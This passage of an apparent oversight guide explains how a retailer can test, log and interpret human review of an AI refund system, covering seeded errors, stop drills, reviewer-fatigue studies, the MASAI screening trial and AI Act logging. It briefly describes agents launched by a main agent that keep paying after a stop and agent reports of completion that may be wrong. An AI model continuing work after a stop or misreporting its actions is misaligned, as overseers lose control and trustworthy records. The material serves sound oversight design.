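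Seeded errors can only resemble errors that someone has already found, so the retailer should have a senior reviewer recheck a random sample of the decisions that reviewers approved. If reviewers really catch 82% of errors, about 2% of the approved decisions should be wrong. If the estimate from the sample is 5%, reviewers are missing about nine of the day's 20 errors instead of four. They are then catching only about 55% of the real errors, which means the seeded errors were too easy to catch.

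### Drills

The retailer needs to know whether reviewers catch errors in single cases, and also what happens when reviewers must stop the system, when no reviewer is available, and when the queue is full.

For the stop drill, a manager tells a reviewer without warning that the system is applying last month's returns policy. The retailer measures the time from that message until the last payment leaves. At full volume, the system releases almost four unreviewed decisions a minute, so about 38 go out if the stop takes ten minutes. The person running the drill should check for payments already on their way to the bank and for agents the main system had started, since these may continue after the stop. AESIA's guide says a system must have a way to deactivate it immediately, and mentions a continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. The drill should therefore continue for about an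 hour after the stop, with staff deciding refunds by hand, and end with a restart by someone authorised to order one.

In the second drill, the reviewer on duty stays logged in but leaves the desk. Software can detect this less easily than a log-out because the queue still shows someone as available. A tester then submits one artificial case for each trigger and checks that the system takes the right default action. For instance, the injury report should suspend sales of a dummy product and reach the company lawyer.

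Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures that matter for multi-agent systems. The retailer can simulate this by adding 60 copies of past cases at once to a duplicate queue, so that real customers don't wait behind them. Three reviewers can together handle five extra cases an hour and would need 12 hours to clear the copies, whereas four would need four hours. Some of the copies should contain seeded errors. If reviewers catch 80% of such errors on an ordinary day but 50% during the drill, they are keeping up by checking less, which a chart of waiting times wouldn't show.

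### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Turan had to assume how quickly reviewers tire. The AI company Anthropic has since published data on people doing a similar task. Its tool Claude Code can ask users for permission before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

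To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

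The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic was promoting did far better on the same commands. If the retailer's reviewers caught 13.6% of errors and never reversed a correct decision, a review would still pay for itself only when the system's decision had at least a 37% chance of being wrong. Reviewing the usual 200 cases would then lose the retailer almost $600 a day.

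There were enough testers that chance can't explain the low figure, as the 95% interval is about 12–16%. But the figure may not apply to other people or settings. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a deleted file. They were also trying to finish a coding task that the prompts kept interrupting, whereas the refund reviewers have no other task. Real users might be more careful because the files are theirs, or less careful because nobody is evaluating them.

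Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that about one person in seven is reliably careful, or that everyone notices about one danger in seven. An employer would choose reviewers carefully in the first case and change the task in the second. The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear or how many testers were in each group. If people who click quickly also see more prompts, some of the fall may reflect who they were rather than how tired they had become.

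Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in a post announcing that automated checks would replace most prompts. It chose the commands and decided which ones counted as dangerous. An independent repeat that tested each person on several commands would resolve many of these doubts. The study is good evidence that frequent prompts during other work can lead people to approve almost automatically, but weaker evidence about people whose whole job is review.

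Other settings have produced very different figures. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond. People with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. They had to answer a specific question about each requirement, which may have helped. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. So a survey of how much reviewers trust the system can't replace a test with seeded errors.

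People can also be more critical of a machine's judgment than of a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used mammograms from 220 women, which either a radiologist or an AI system had read first. Second readers' odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first, and its first readings contained more false alarms.

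### A randomised test of a routing rule

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers catch errors, but not whether a routing rule gives better outcomes than the process it replaces. The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial answered that question for breast screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans.

In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that scans scoring 1–9 went to one radiologist and scans scoring 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

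Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results and adds the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one is due or within two years. Counting these comes closest to counting the cancers that screening missed.

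| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

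With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that the new process would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, which they did. This is a *non-inferiority* result, meaning the new process isn't worse by more than an agreed margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* leads with the fall from 93 interval cancers to 82, which a reader could easily mistake for proof of an improvement. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.031).

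The MASAI trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation because it measured what happened to patients when ordinary clinics used the rule. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial provides no evidence about releasing the 1,800 refunds that no person sees. It changed both the number of readers and the marks on the scans, so it can't separate their effects. It also didn't count how often radiologists corrected the AI.

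A newer model could also change the routing even if the rule stayed the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one commercial system on past mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under a rule like MASAI's, this update would send more of those cancers to a second reader, but another update might send fewer.

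The MASAI team checked safety before it had final results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference wasn't significant at that point, and the team reported it as evidence that detection hadn't fallen. The retailer could run a similar check between the steps of its release.

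The retailer could also copy MASAI's randomised comparison. Suppose 2.5% of refunds are wrong under both the old process and the new one. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% rise in errors, the retailer would need about 18,000 judged refunds in each group, which would cost over $140,000. Ruling out a 50% rise would take only about 3,700 in each group. The retailer would have to pay for these judgements because most wrongly paid refunds would otherwise never come to light. MASAI avoided this cost because missed cancers were eventually diagnosed.

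### What helps reviewers

A system can pass a pilot even if human reviewers add nothing to its own performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

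In one task that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The retailer should therefore compare its reviewers' final decisions with the system's decisions on the same escalated cases, as well as with the old process.

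The experiments predate today's models, and most of them gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told whether they had been right. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations of the AI's answer made no significant difference on average. In the reanalysis, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when they got explanations without feedback (−0.31 standard deviations), and tended to do better when they got both (0.30, though the interval includes zero). No study had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Feedback is easy to try, however. The retailer could test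 reviewers with seeded errors, show them what they missed, and test them again with new ones.

Reviewers might also do better if they decide before they see the AI's answer, but *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no significant overall difference between answering first and seeing the AI's answer first. In this randomised trial, 70 doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 percentage points. The AI scored 87–90% alone, so following it usually helped. The retailer needs to know how often reviewers catch a wrong answer, but the trial measured the quality of the doctors' whole answers. When doctors answered first, the AI's opinion may also not have been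 independent, because they pasted in their own answers and the transcripts suggest that these influenced it.

A reviewer's first answer is still useful for measurement. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how many decisions changed from correct to incorrect and how many from incorrect to correct. The retailer could do this for a random tenth of pilot cases to avoid slowing every review. The counts would show whether the system's answer leads reviewers to abandon correct judgements.

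The form of a model's explanation seems to affect reviewers' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When the model's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning, but 63–80% of the time if they saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, which accounts for part of the gain. On cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

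Showing reviewers more information can also make them less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, showing its verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning, made people less accurate than they would have been with no help. Showing two opposing verdicts side by side seemed to reduce the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests another remedy. On questions where the model had low confidence, people who saw its top answers usually adopted wrong ones. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. Refund reviewers could answer "Does the photo show damage?" and "Is the receipt less than 30 days old?" before the screen shows them the proposed decision.

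Support for training reviewers comes more from advice than from trials. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends practising with deliberately wrong AI advice and making an independent assessment first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they are trained to use it. Both ideas are plausible, and seeded errors already provide the practice material.

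Since the findings vary so much by task, the retailer has to test its own screen. It could randomly assign seeded errors to two versions of the screen, but 60 errors won't be enough to choose between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 82%, it needs about 195 seeded errors for each version. A small pilot can show whether the retailer's reviewers are adequate, but rarely which of two good designs is better.

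### When the pilot can end

The retailer should write its pass marks before the pilot starts and name the person who will decide whether the pilot has met them. The marks below are based on its own costs, so another organisation would need different ones. A good result on one test can't offset a failure on another, because fast reviews don't make up for missed errors. After a failure, the retailer should change something and retest with new cases.

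Review that passes the pilot could still lose money. It would lose about $120 a day if the true detection rate were at the bottom of its interval and the true rate of wrong reversals were at the top. Both rates are unlikely to be at those extremes at once, and later checks should reveal it if they are.

| Measure | Test | Pass mark | If the retailer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 120 seeded errors, spread over the whole working day | Reviewers catch at least 94 | Change the screen, give feedback or shorten review sessions |
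| Wrong reversals | A senior reviewer rechecks all overrides until reviewers have seen 1,000 correct decisions | No more than 20 wrong reversals | Clarify the returns policy and show reviewers the cases they reversed |
| Waiting time | Every escalated case for ten working days at the last step before full release, plus the full-queue drill | No more than 2% miss the 30-minute window for cancelling a refund, and detection holds up in the drill | Add a reviewer or remove a trigger that finds few errors |
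| Stop time | Three unannounced drills on different days | The last payment leaves within five minutes each time, and staff can continue by hand | Fix the cause and repeat all three drills |
| Subgroup results | A separate set of 120 seeded errors for goods from outside sellers, and another for the last two hours of the day | Reviewers catch at least 94 in each set | Keep outside sellers' goods under full review, or move reviewers to other work late in the day |

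## Recording interventions in production

After the pilot, no senior reviewer rechecks every override. If a customer complains in March about a refund decision from October, the retailer has to answer using what the software stored at the time of the decision.

A record that someone clicked "approve" is easy to store but proves little. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a thread on a European Commission forum, imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which confidence score and model version were behind the recommendation, and whether the clinician could still intervene. Phiri believes few organisations could, but offers no survey and is promoting a framework for such records. The question is still a good test of a log. In a reply, Royce Priem adds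 that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision. What was on the screen, for example, cannot be recovered later if nobody stored it.

Someone who wasn't there should be able to tell from each refund's record what the AI system proposed, which trigger fired and what the reviewer saw. The record should also show who decided and with what authority, how long the decision took, what changed and why, and what happened afterwards.

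### One overridden refund

For example, the payment service might hold a $340 refund for a coffee machine because it exceeds $300. The reviewer might then notice that the system applied the old 60-day returns limit instead of the 30-day limit for orders placed since 1 August.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Refund 48213, with links to every other event in the case |
| Proposal | Pay $340 to the original card; 5 October, 10:02 |
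| Score | 3% estimated chance of error |
| Model and prompt | The supplier's exact model version; prompt version 31 |
| Policy | The system used returns policy version 7; version 8 was in force |
| Triggers | List version 12, with limits of $300 and 8.3%. Refund amount: fired. All others: checked, didn't fire |
| What the reviewer saw | Screen layout 5, with a copy of the order, the customer's message, the proposal and the reason for escalation. The reviewer opened the receipt but not the photo |
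| Reviewer and authority | R-17, payments reviewer, who may decide refunds up to $1,000 |
| Times | Queued 10:02, opened 10:09, decided 10:15, deadline 10:32 |
| Options | Approve, change the amount, refuse, ask the customer, pass to a manager. The payment was still on hold |
| Decision | Refuse; amount changed from $340 to $0 |
| Reason code | AI error |
| Reason in words | "Bought 25 August, 41 days ago. Limit is 30 days. Proposal used the old 60." |
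| Effect | The payment service confirmed at 10:15 that it had sent nothing |
| Afterwards | The customer asked for another review on 8 October. A senior reviewer upheld the refusal |

The trigger field shows that the retailer caught this error only because the refund was large. The system estimated a 3% chance of error, so the confidence trigger didn't fire, and a $200 refund with the same mistake would have gone out unreviewed. The policy field lets the retailer find every refund since August that the system decided under version 7. It couldn't do this with the basic list of fields that AWS recommends: the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and any further escalation. AWS also recommends recording the reviewer's reasons, but it doesn't mention policy or prompt versions there.

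The order record may change the next day, so a link to it isn't enough to show what the reviewer saw. AWS advises storing the full context, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, before notifying the reviewer. The reviewer may look at only a small part of this, so the retailer should also record the screen layout and which attachments the reviewer opened. The record should include the model's written reasoning because the reviewer may have relied on it, but that reasoning isn't a dependable account of why the model reached its answer.

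The "effect" entry has to come from the payment service, because an agent that reports "refund cancelled" may be mistaken. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes this a design principle for agents that help run X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory. An agent's plan, its memory of an approval or its statement that it has finished must not replace the record of what someone authorised or what the equipment did. The paper also recommends logging every tool call with its inputs and result, in a searchable form.

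### Events that leave no entry

The log needs to record approvals as well as overrides, because none of the rates in this control can be calculated from overrides alone. The careful team's 19 overrides in a day are 9.5% of its 200 reviews, the other 181 of which were approvals. If the team had done only 100 reviews, the same 19 overrides would be 19%.

A subtler mistake is to log timeouts as approvals. When the retailer had only two reviewers, they reviewed 160 of the 200 escalated cases, and the default action released the other 40. If the reviewers overrode 15 decisions, the override rate is 15 out of 160, or 9.4%. Labeling the 40 releases "approved" would lower the apparent rate to 7.5% and record 40 human reviews that never took place. The log needs separate labels, such as "approved by R-17" and "released because nobody answered", even though the customer receives the same money either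 way.

Edits can disappear from the log in the same way. A reviewer who cuts a refund from $340 to $290 and then clicks "approve" has replaced the system's decision. If six of the day's 19 overrides are edits of this kind and the log keeps only the final click, the override rate falls from 9.5% to 6.5%. The software should store the amounts before and after review and automatically check whether they differ. The log also needs a separate entry for each request for a receipt. Otherwise, the days spent waiting for the customer look like a slow review.

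*prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft logging standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, usefully defines "events" to include an expected change that doesn't occur. Nobody clicks anything when a deadline passes, so the retailer needs software to detect the missing response. When a case joins the queue, the software can log its deadline. A separate timer then checks for an answer and, if there is none, records the timeout and the default action that followed.

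The retailer should record stops the same way. Suppose a reviewer orders a stop at 11:00 and the main agent confirms it five seconds later, but another agent it launched keeps paying refunds until 11:09. A log kept by the main agent would list the stop as successful. The retailer should record the order, who gave it and its intended scope, then each component's confirmation and the time of the last payment. It would find the failure by comparing the confirmations with that time.

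The 1,800 unescalated requests a day also need entries, recording the proposal, the score, the versions and that no trigger fired. The retailer needs these entries to calculate the escalation rate, to draw its audit sample, and to investigate customer complaints about requests for which there is no reviewer to ask. If an entry takes 20 kilobytes without photos, 2,000 a day take up about 7 gigabytes in six months, which costs very little to store. Where a standing approval let a payment through, the entry should identify that approval so that someone can check whether it was still valid and covered the payment.

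Errors planted to test reviewers also belong in the log, with a label that reviewers can't see. Without the label, six planted errors a day would count as real ones.

### Reason codes

Software can fill in most of the record, but only the reviewer knows why they disagreed. The reviewer can choose a code from a short list, so that the retailer can count reasons, and add a sentence of free text to explain the individual case.

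| Code | When to use it | Example | Who follows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error | The system had the facts it needed and still got the answer wrong | It misread the date on the receipt | Head of data |
| Missing information | The reviewer used a fact that the system didn't have | The courier confirmed by phone that the parcel was lost | The engineer who maintains the data links |
| Policy exception | The system followed the policy, and the reviewer was allowed to depart from it | A goodwill refund for a return that came two days late | Head of customer service |
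| Reviewer preference | The policy allowed either answer | The reviewer chose store credit over a card refund | Quality manager |
| Other | No other code fits; a note is compulsory | A colleague had already refunded the customer by phone | Quality manager |

Suppose reviewers override 100 decisions in a week and attribute 55 to AI errors, 20 to missing information, 15 to policy exceptions and 10 to their own preferences. If the retailer used all 100 as corrections when retraining the model, a quarter of the examples would teach it to copy the reviewers' exceptions and preferences. Fixing the 20 cases of missing information requires a better data connection, which retraining wouldn't provide.

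The boundaries between the categories in the table aren't always clear. The coffee-machine refund went wrong because the system was still using the old returns policy. The model may have followed its instructions perfectly, in which case the person who failed to update them made the mistake. A reviewer can't be expected to know this, so "AI error" should cover the whole system, including its instructions. Engineers can then find the cause from the version fields.

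"Other" stays rare only if someone reads the notes. If more than about five of the week's 100 overrides are coded "Other", the quality manager should look for a pattern. Several notes about refunds already made by phone would justify a new code. The manager can usually remove another code at the same time to keep the list short, since a reviewer with 25 options will tend to choose one near the top. For the same reason, the screen shouldn't preselect a reason.

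A reason code is one person's opinion, and the retailer can test it by having a second reviewer code the same overrides without seeing the first answer. Some agreement will happen by luck. If both people chose codes at random in the proportions above, they would agree 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² of the time, or 37.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

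Agreement on 60% of cases gives a kappa of only 0.36, whereas agreement on 85% gives 0.76. If kappa is 0.36, the retailer should rewrite the definitions before acting on the counts.

The free text should name the fact that changed the decision. In Phiri's thread, Mototsugu Shiraki argues that a rationale which records only the conclusion is just a label. He also suggests recording what the person was trying to protect, because almost any outcome can be attributed to "clinical judgment" afterwards. His full four-part scheme would take too long for a six-minute review, but one sentence written before anyone knows the outcome gives the retailer most of the benefit.

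Asking for a reason only when reviewers override gives a tired reviewer a small incentive to approve, since the code and the sentence might take 30 seconds and approval one click. The retailer could also ask for a sentence on a random tenth of approvals, but reviewers should not find out which ones until after they decide.

### Why time on screen is weak evidence

The time between opening a case and deciding it may not show how carefully the reviewer examined it. The record for the coffee machine shows six minutes, but the reviewer could have spent five of them on the phone. Someone who opens ten cases in separate tabs at 9:00 and decides the last one at 10:00 appears to have studied it for an hour. An experienced reviewer, however, may need only 20 seconds to recognise a forged receipt that they have seen three times that week.

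Very short review times are more informative. Reading a 400-word message takes about a minute and a half at an ordinary pace, so someone who approved the refund after four seconds can't have read it. But they may not have needed to if the order record alone settled the matter, so the retailer can reasonably send such cases for a second look but shouldn't treat them as misconduct. Reviewers can meet a minimum time by leaving the window open.

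Opening an attachment is slightly better evidence, because a reviewer who never opened the receipt can't have checked it. Neither measure can replace seeded errors as a test of whether reviewers notice mistakes.

### What agent-tracing software leaves out

Many companies will already have detailed technical records of what their AI agents do. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, publishes conventions that give such records common field names. In the versions published during 2025, the conventions for generative AI covered model calls, agent runs and tool use, with fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens and the tool. Recording the full text of prompts and answers was optional. The conventions had no fields for a reviewer's identity, authority, decision or reason, so companies that wanted them had to create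 their own. The project still labelled the conventions as under development, so the retailer should check which version its software uses.

Adding custom fields for the reviewer only partly solves the problem. OpenTelemetry divides a task into timed operations called spans, and software normally sends a span when the operation ends. If the software crashes while a refund waits for an answer, there may be no span for the wait. Engineering teams also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow software, but a team that kept one trace in ten would lose the records of about nine overrides in ten.

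The retailer should therefore write human decisions to a separate store that keeps all of them, and link it to the technical trace with a shared case number. AWS describes a similar split for its own products. The workflow software records that an approval came back, but the reviewing application must supply the reviewer's identity and reasons. A third log records what the agent did. Joining these logs depends on accurate clocks. If the payment service's clock runs two minutes behind the reviewing application's, a properly approved payment can appear to have gone out before the approval.

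### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's compilation lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

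Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a record of who reviewed an output or why they disagreed with it.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires.

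The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If a recruitment firm rents a screening tool that runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold most of the logs. Article 13 says the instructions for use must, where relevant, describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs, but the firm would do well to write its access to the logs into the contract. The duty also covers only logs that the AI system generates automatically, so a reason that a reviewer types into a separate application may fall outside it.

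These duties start on the same dates as the oversight rules. Like those rules, they don't cover the refund system, so for the retailer they are only a guide.

### Two unfinished standards

Engineers who want more detail than Article 12 gives will have to wait for ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, and its European companion, EN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, says the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. In early June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national members comment. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development in July.

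Catalogue entries for the two drafts give publication dates in May and June 2027. The European one could come sooner under a temporary shortcut for AI standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry result is positive, the final vote can be skipped. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so a first edition might appear with known criticisms unanswered.

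A published standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow it are then presumed to meet the matching requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage. A supplier who claims today that its logs "comply with EN 18229-1" is referring to a draft.

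The scope of EN 18229-1 has also narrowed. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) described the standard as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split these subjects across three parts, and Part 1 now covers only logging. Human oversight is in Part 3, which DIN (2026), the German standards body, put out for public comment until 7 October.

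The drafts may change, but their contents are already useful. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, suggests that a log entry can contain a time, a source, an event type, the data and a severity level. It lists a user's override as one event type and allows manual entries. The technical documentation would have to specify how the system interacts with human controllers and what happens when the log fails, for instance because its memory is full. According to the introduction, nobody can fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. The retailer should therefore expect to add fields, and should give the record format a version number.

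A log could meet the European draft's definition of traceability without recording whether the reviewer had enough information to decide. For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the AI system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

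### Protecting the log from changes

People may have reasons to alter a log after something goes wrong, and ordinary software faults can damage it. The basic protection is to let the software add entries but not change or delete them. If R-17 chose the wrong reason code, the correction becomes a new entry with its own time and author, and the original stays.

A *hash chain* makes tampering easier to detect. A hash function H turns any data into a short string, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different string. Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

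hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone changes Tuesday's $340 to $34, Tuesday's hash and all later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from that point. The retailer should therefore give the latest hash to someone outside the team every evening, perhaps its auditor, so that a recalculated chain wouldn't match the outside copy.

The chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start or an event that was never logged. To find those, the retailer needs to compare the log with another source. It can match each day's bank payments against the log and investigate any payment without an entry.

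If the log fails, the retailer can hold large transfers and let small refunds continue, as it does when the review queue fails, while the payment service keeps its own temporary entries.

### Access, privacy and how long to keep records

A complete record may contain a customer's name, address, card details and a photo of their kitchen. The message about the kettle that gave a boy an electric shock may also contain health information, which has extra protection under EU data-protection law. Copying this data into a log that many engineers can open creates a new risk.

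Different people need different parts of the log. An engineer looking for errors under policy version 7 needs the proposal, the score and the versions, but rarely the customer's name. A manager handling a complaint needs the whole case. The retailer can keep the messages, photos and names in separate storage with tighter access, and put only a reference and a fingerprint of them in the main log. It can then delete a customer's details without breaking the hash chain. The fingerprint needs a secret key because, without one, anyone could guess short data such as a phone number, hash each guess and look for a match.

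Six months is too short for some purposes. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, doctors counted cancers that were found up to two years after a clear result. A hospital that deleted its AI logs after six months could no longer check how the system had scored many of those scans. Where harm is irreversible, the European draft would require organisations to keep logs until they can identify the harm and trace its cause. Under Article 18 of the Act, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, so an investigator might be able to read how a control was designed long after the logs showing how it worked have been deleted.

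Longer storage also exposes more personal data. The retailer could keep the full context for one year and the main entries, without customers' details, for three years. It should check both periods against its data-protection duties and the time limits for legal claims.

### When managers use the log to watch staff

The log also records the reviewers' work in detail, including how fast each one decides and how often they disagree with the system. AWS recommends checking workflow data for signs of reviewer fatigue, which is hard to do without some of this detail, but it doesn't discuss how reviewers may react to being monitored.

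If managers use the log in appraisals, reviewers have a reason to write what will look good to their managers. Someone who chose store credit on a hunch may select "AI error", because "reviewer preference" looks arbitrary. A reviewer with a low override rate may refuse a few borderline refunds to appear alert. Others may paste the same safe sentence into every case. The log would look complete, but the retailer would retrain its system on false reasons.

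The retailer can check for this using the second reviewer, who codes a sample of overrides. If the second reviewer attributes 10% of the sample to preference and the original reviewers attributed only 2% to it, the original codes probably aren't honest.

Replacing names with codes such as R-17 gives little protection when three people share a shift and the rota is on the wall. But the retailer can't remove identities altogether, since an auditor may need to confirm that R-17 had the authority to decide a $340 refund. It can report results by team, limit named records to coaching, complaints and suspected misconduct, and log who looks at them. It should explain these rules to reviewers before logging starts, because reviewers are more likely to give their real reasons if they know what managers will do with them. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives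 before using a high-risk AI system at work. That could include software that automatically grades the reviewers, but an ordinary log doesn't trigger the duty.

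## Reading override patterns

Once the log is complete, the retailer can calculate an override rate for any week. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper on a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against treating this rate as a grade for the AI system. Almost no overrides may mean that the system works very well or that people rely on it too much. A high rate may mean that the system is badly calibrated, the staff are badly trained or the screen is confusing.

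### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Some overrides catch an error and others reverse a correct decision. Let e be the share of reviewed decisions that the AI system got wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. Then

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f.

The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer created:

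final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose two reviewers each decide 1,000 escalated refunds, and the system was wrong on 100 in each batch, so e is 10%. Reviewer A has d = 82% and f = 2%, while Reviewer B has d = 10% and f = 10%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 82 | 10 |
| Correct decisions reversed, out of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
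| Final error rate | 3.6% | 18% |

With no review, the error rate would have been 10%. B's overrides are unrelated to whether the system was wrong, so overriding one case in ten at random would do equally well. After paying for the reviews, the retailer gains $1,120 from A's batch and loses $10,400 on B's.

Each correct override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The share is 82% for A and 10% for B. This share is more useful than the override rate, but someone has to recheck the overrides to measure it.

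Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose A's override rate falls from 10% to 6%. The system may have improved, with e falling to 5%, which would lower the final error rate to 2.8%. Or A may have become less attentive, with d falling to 42%, which would raise the final error rate to 7.6%. The override rate can also fall when neither the system nor A has changed. If the retailer widens a trigger and adds 100 easier cases a day, of which 3% are wrong, A's override rate drops to about 8%.

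### Audit samples

An *audit sample* is a set of cases drawn at random for a careful second review. Suppose a team that performs like A reviews 2,000 refunds in ten days, overriding 200 and approving 1,800. A senior reviewer rechecks 100 of the overrides and finds that 82 were right, then rechecks 200 of the approvals and finds four errors.

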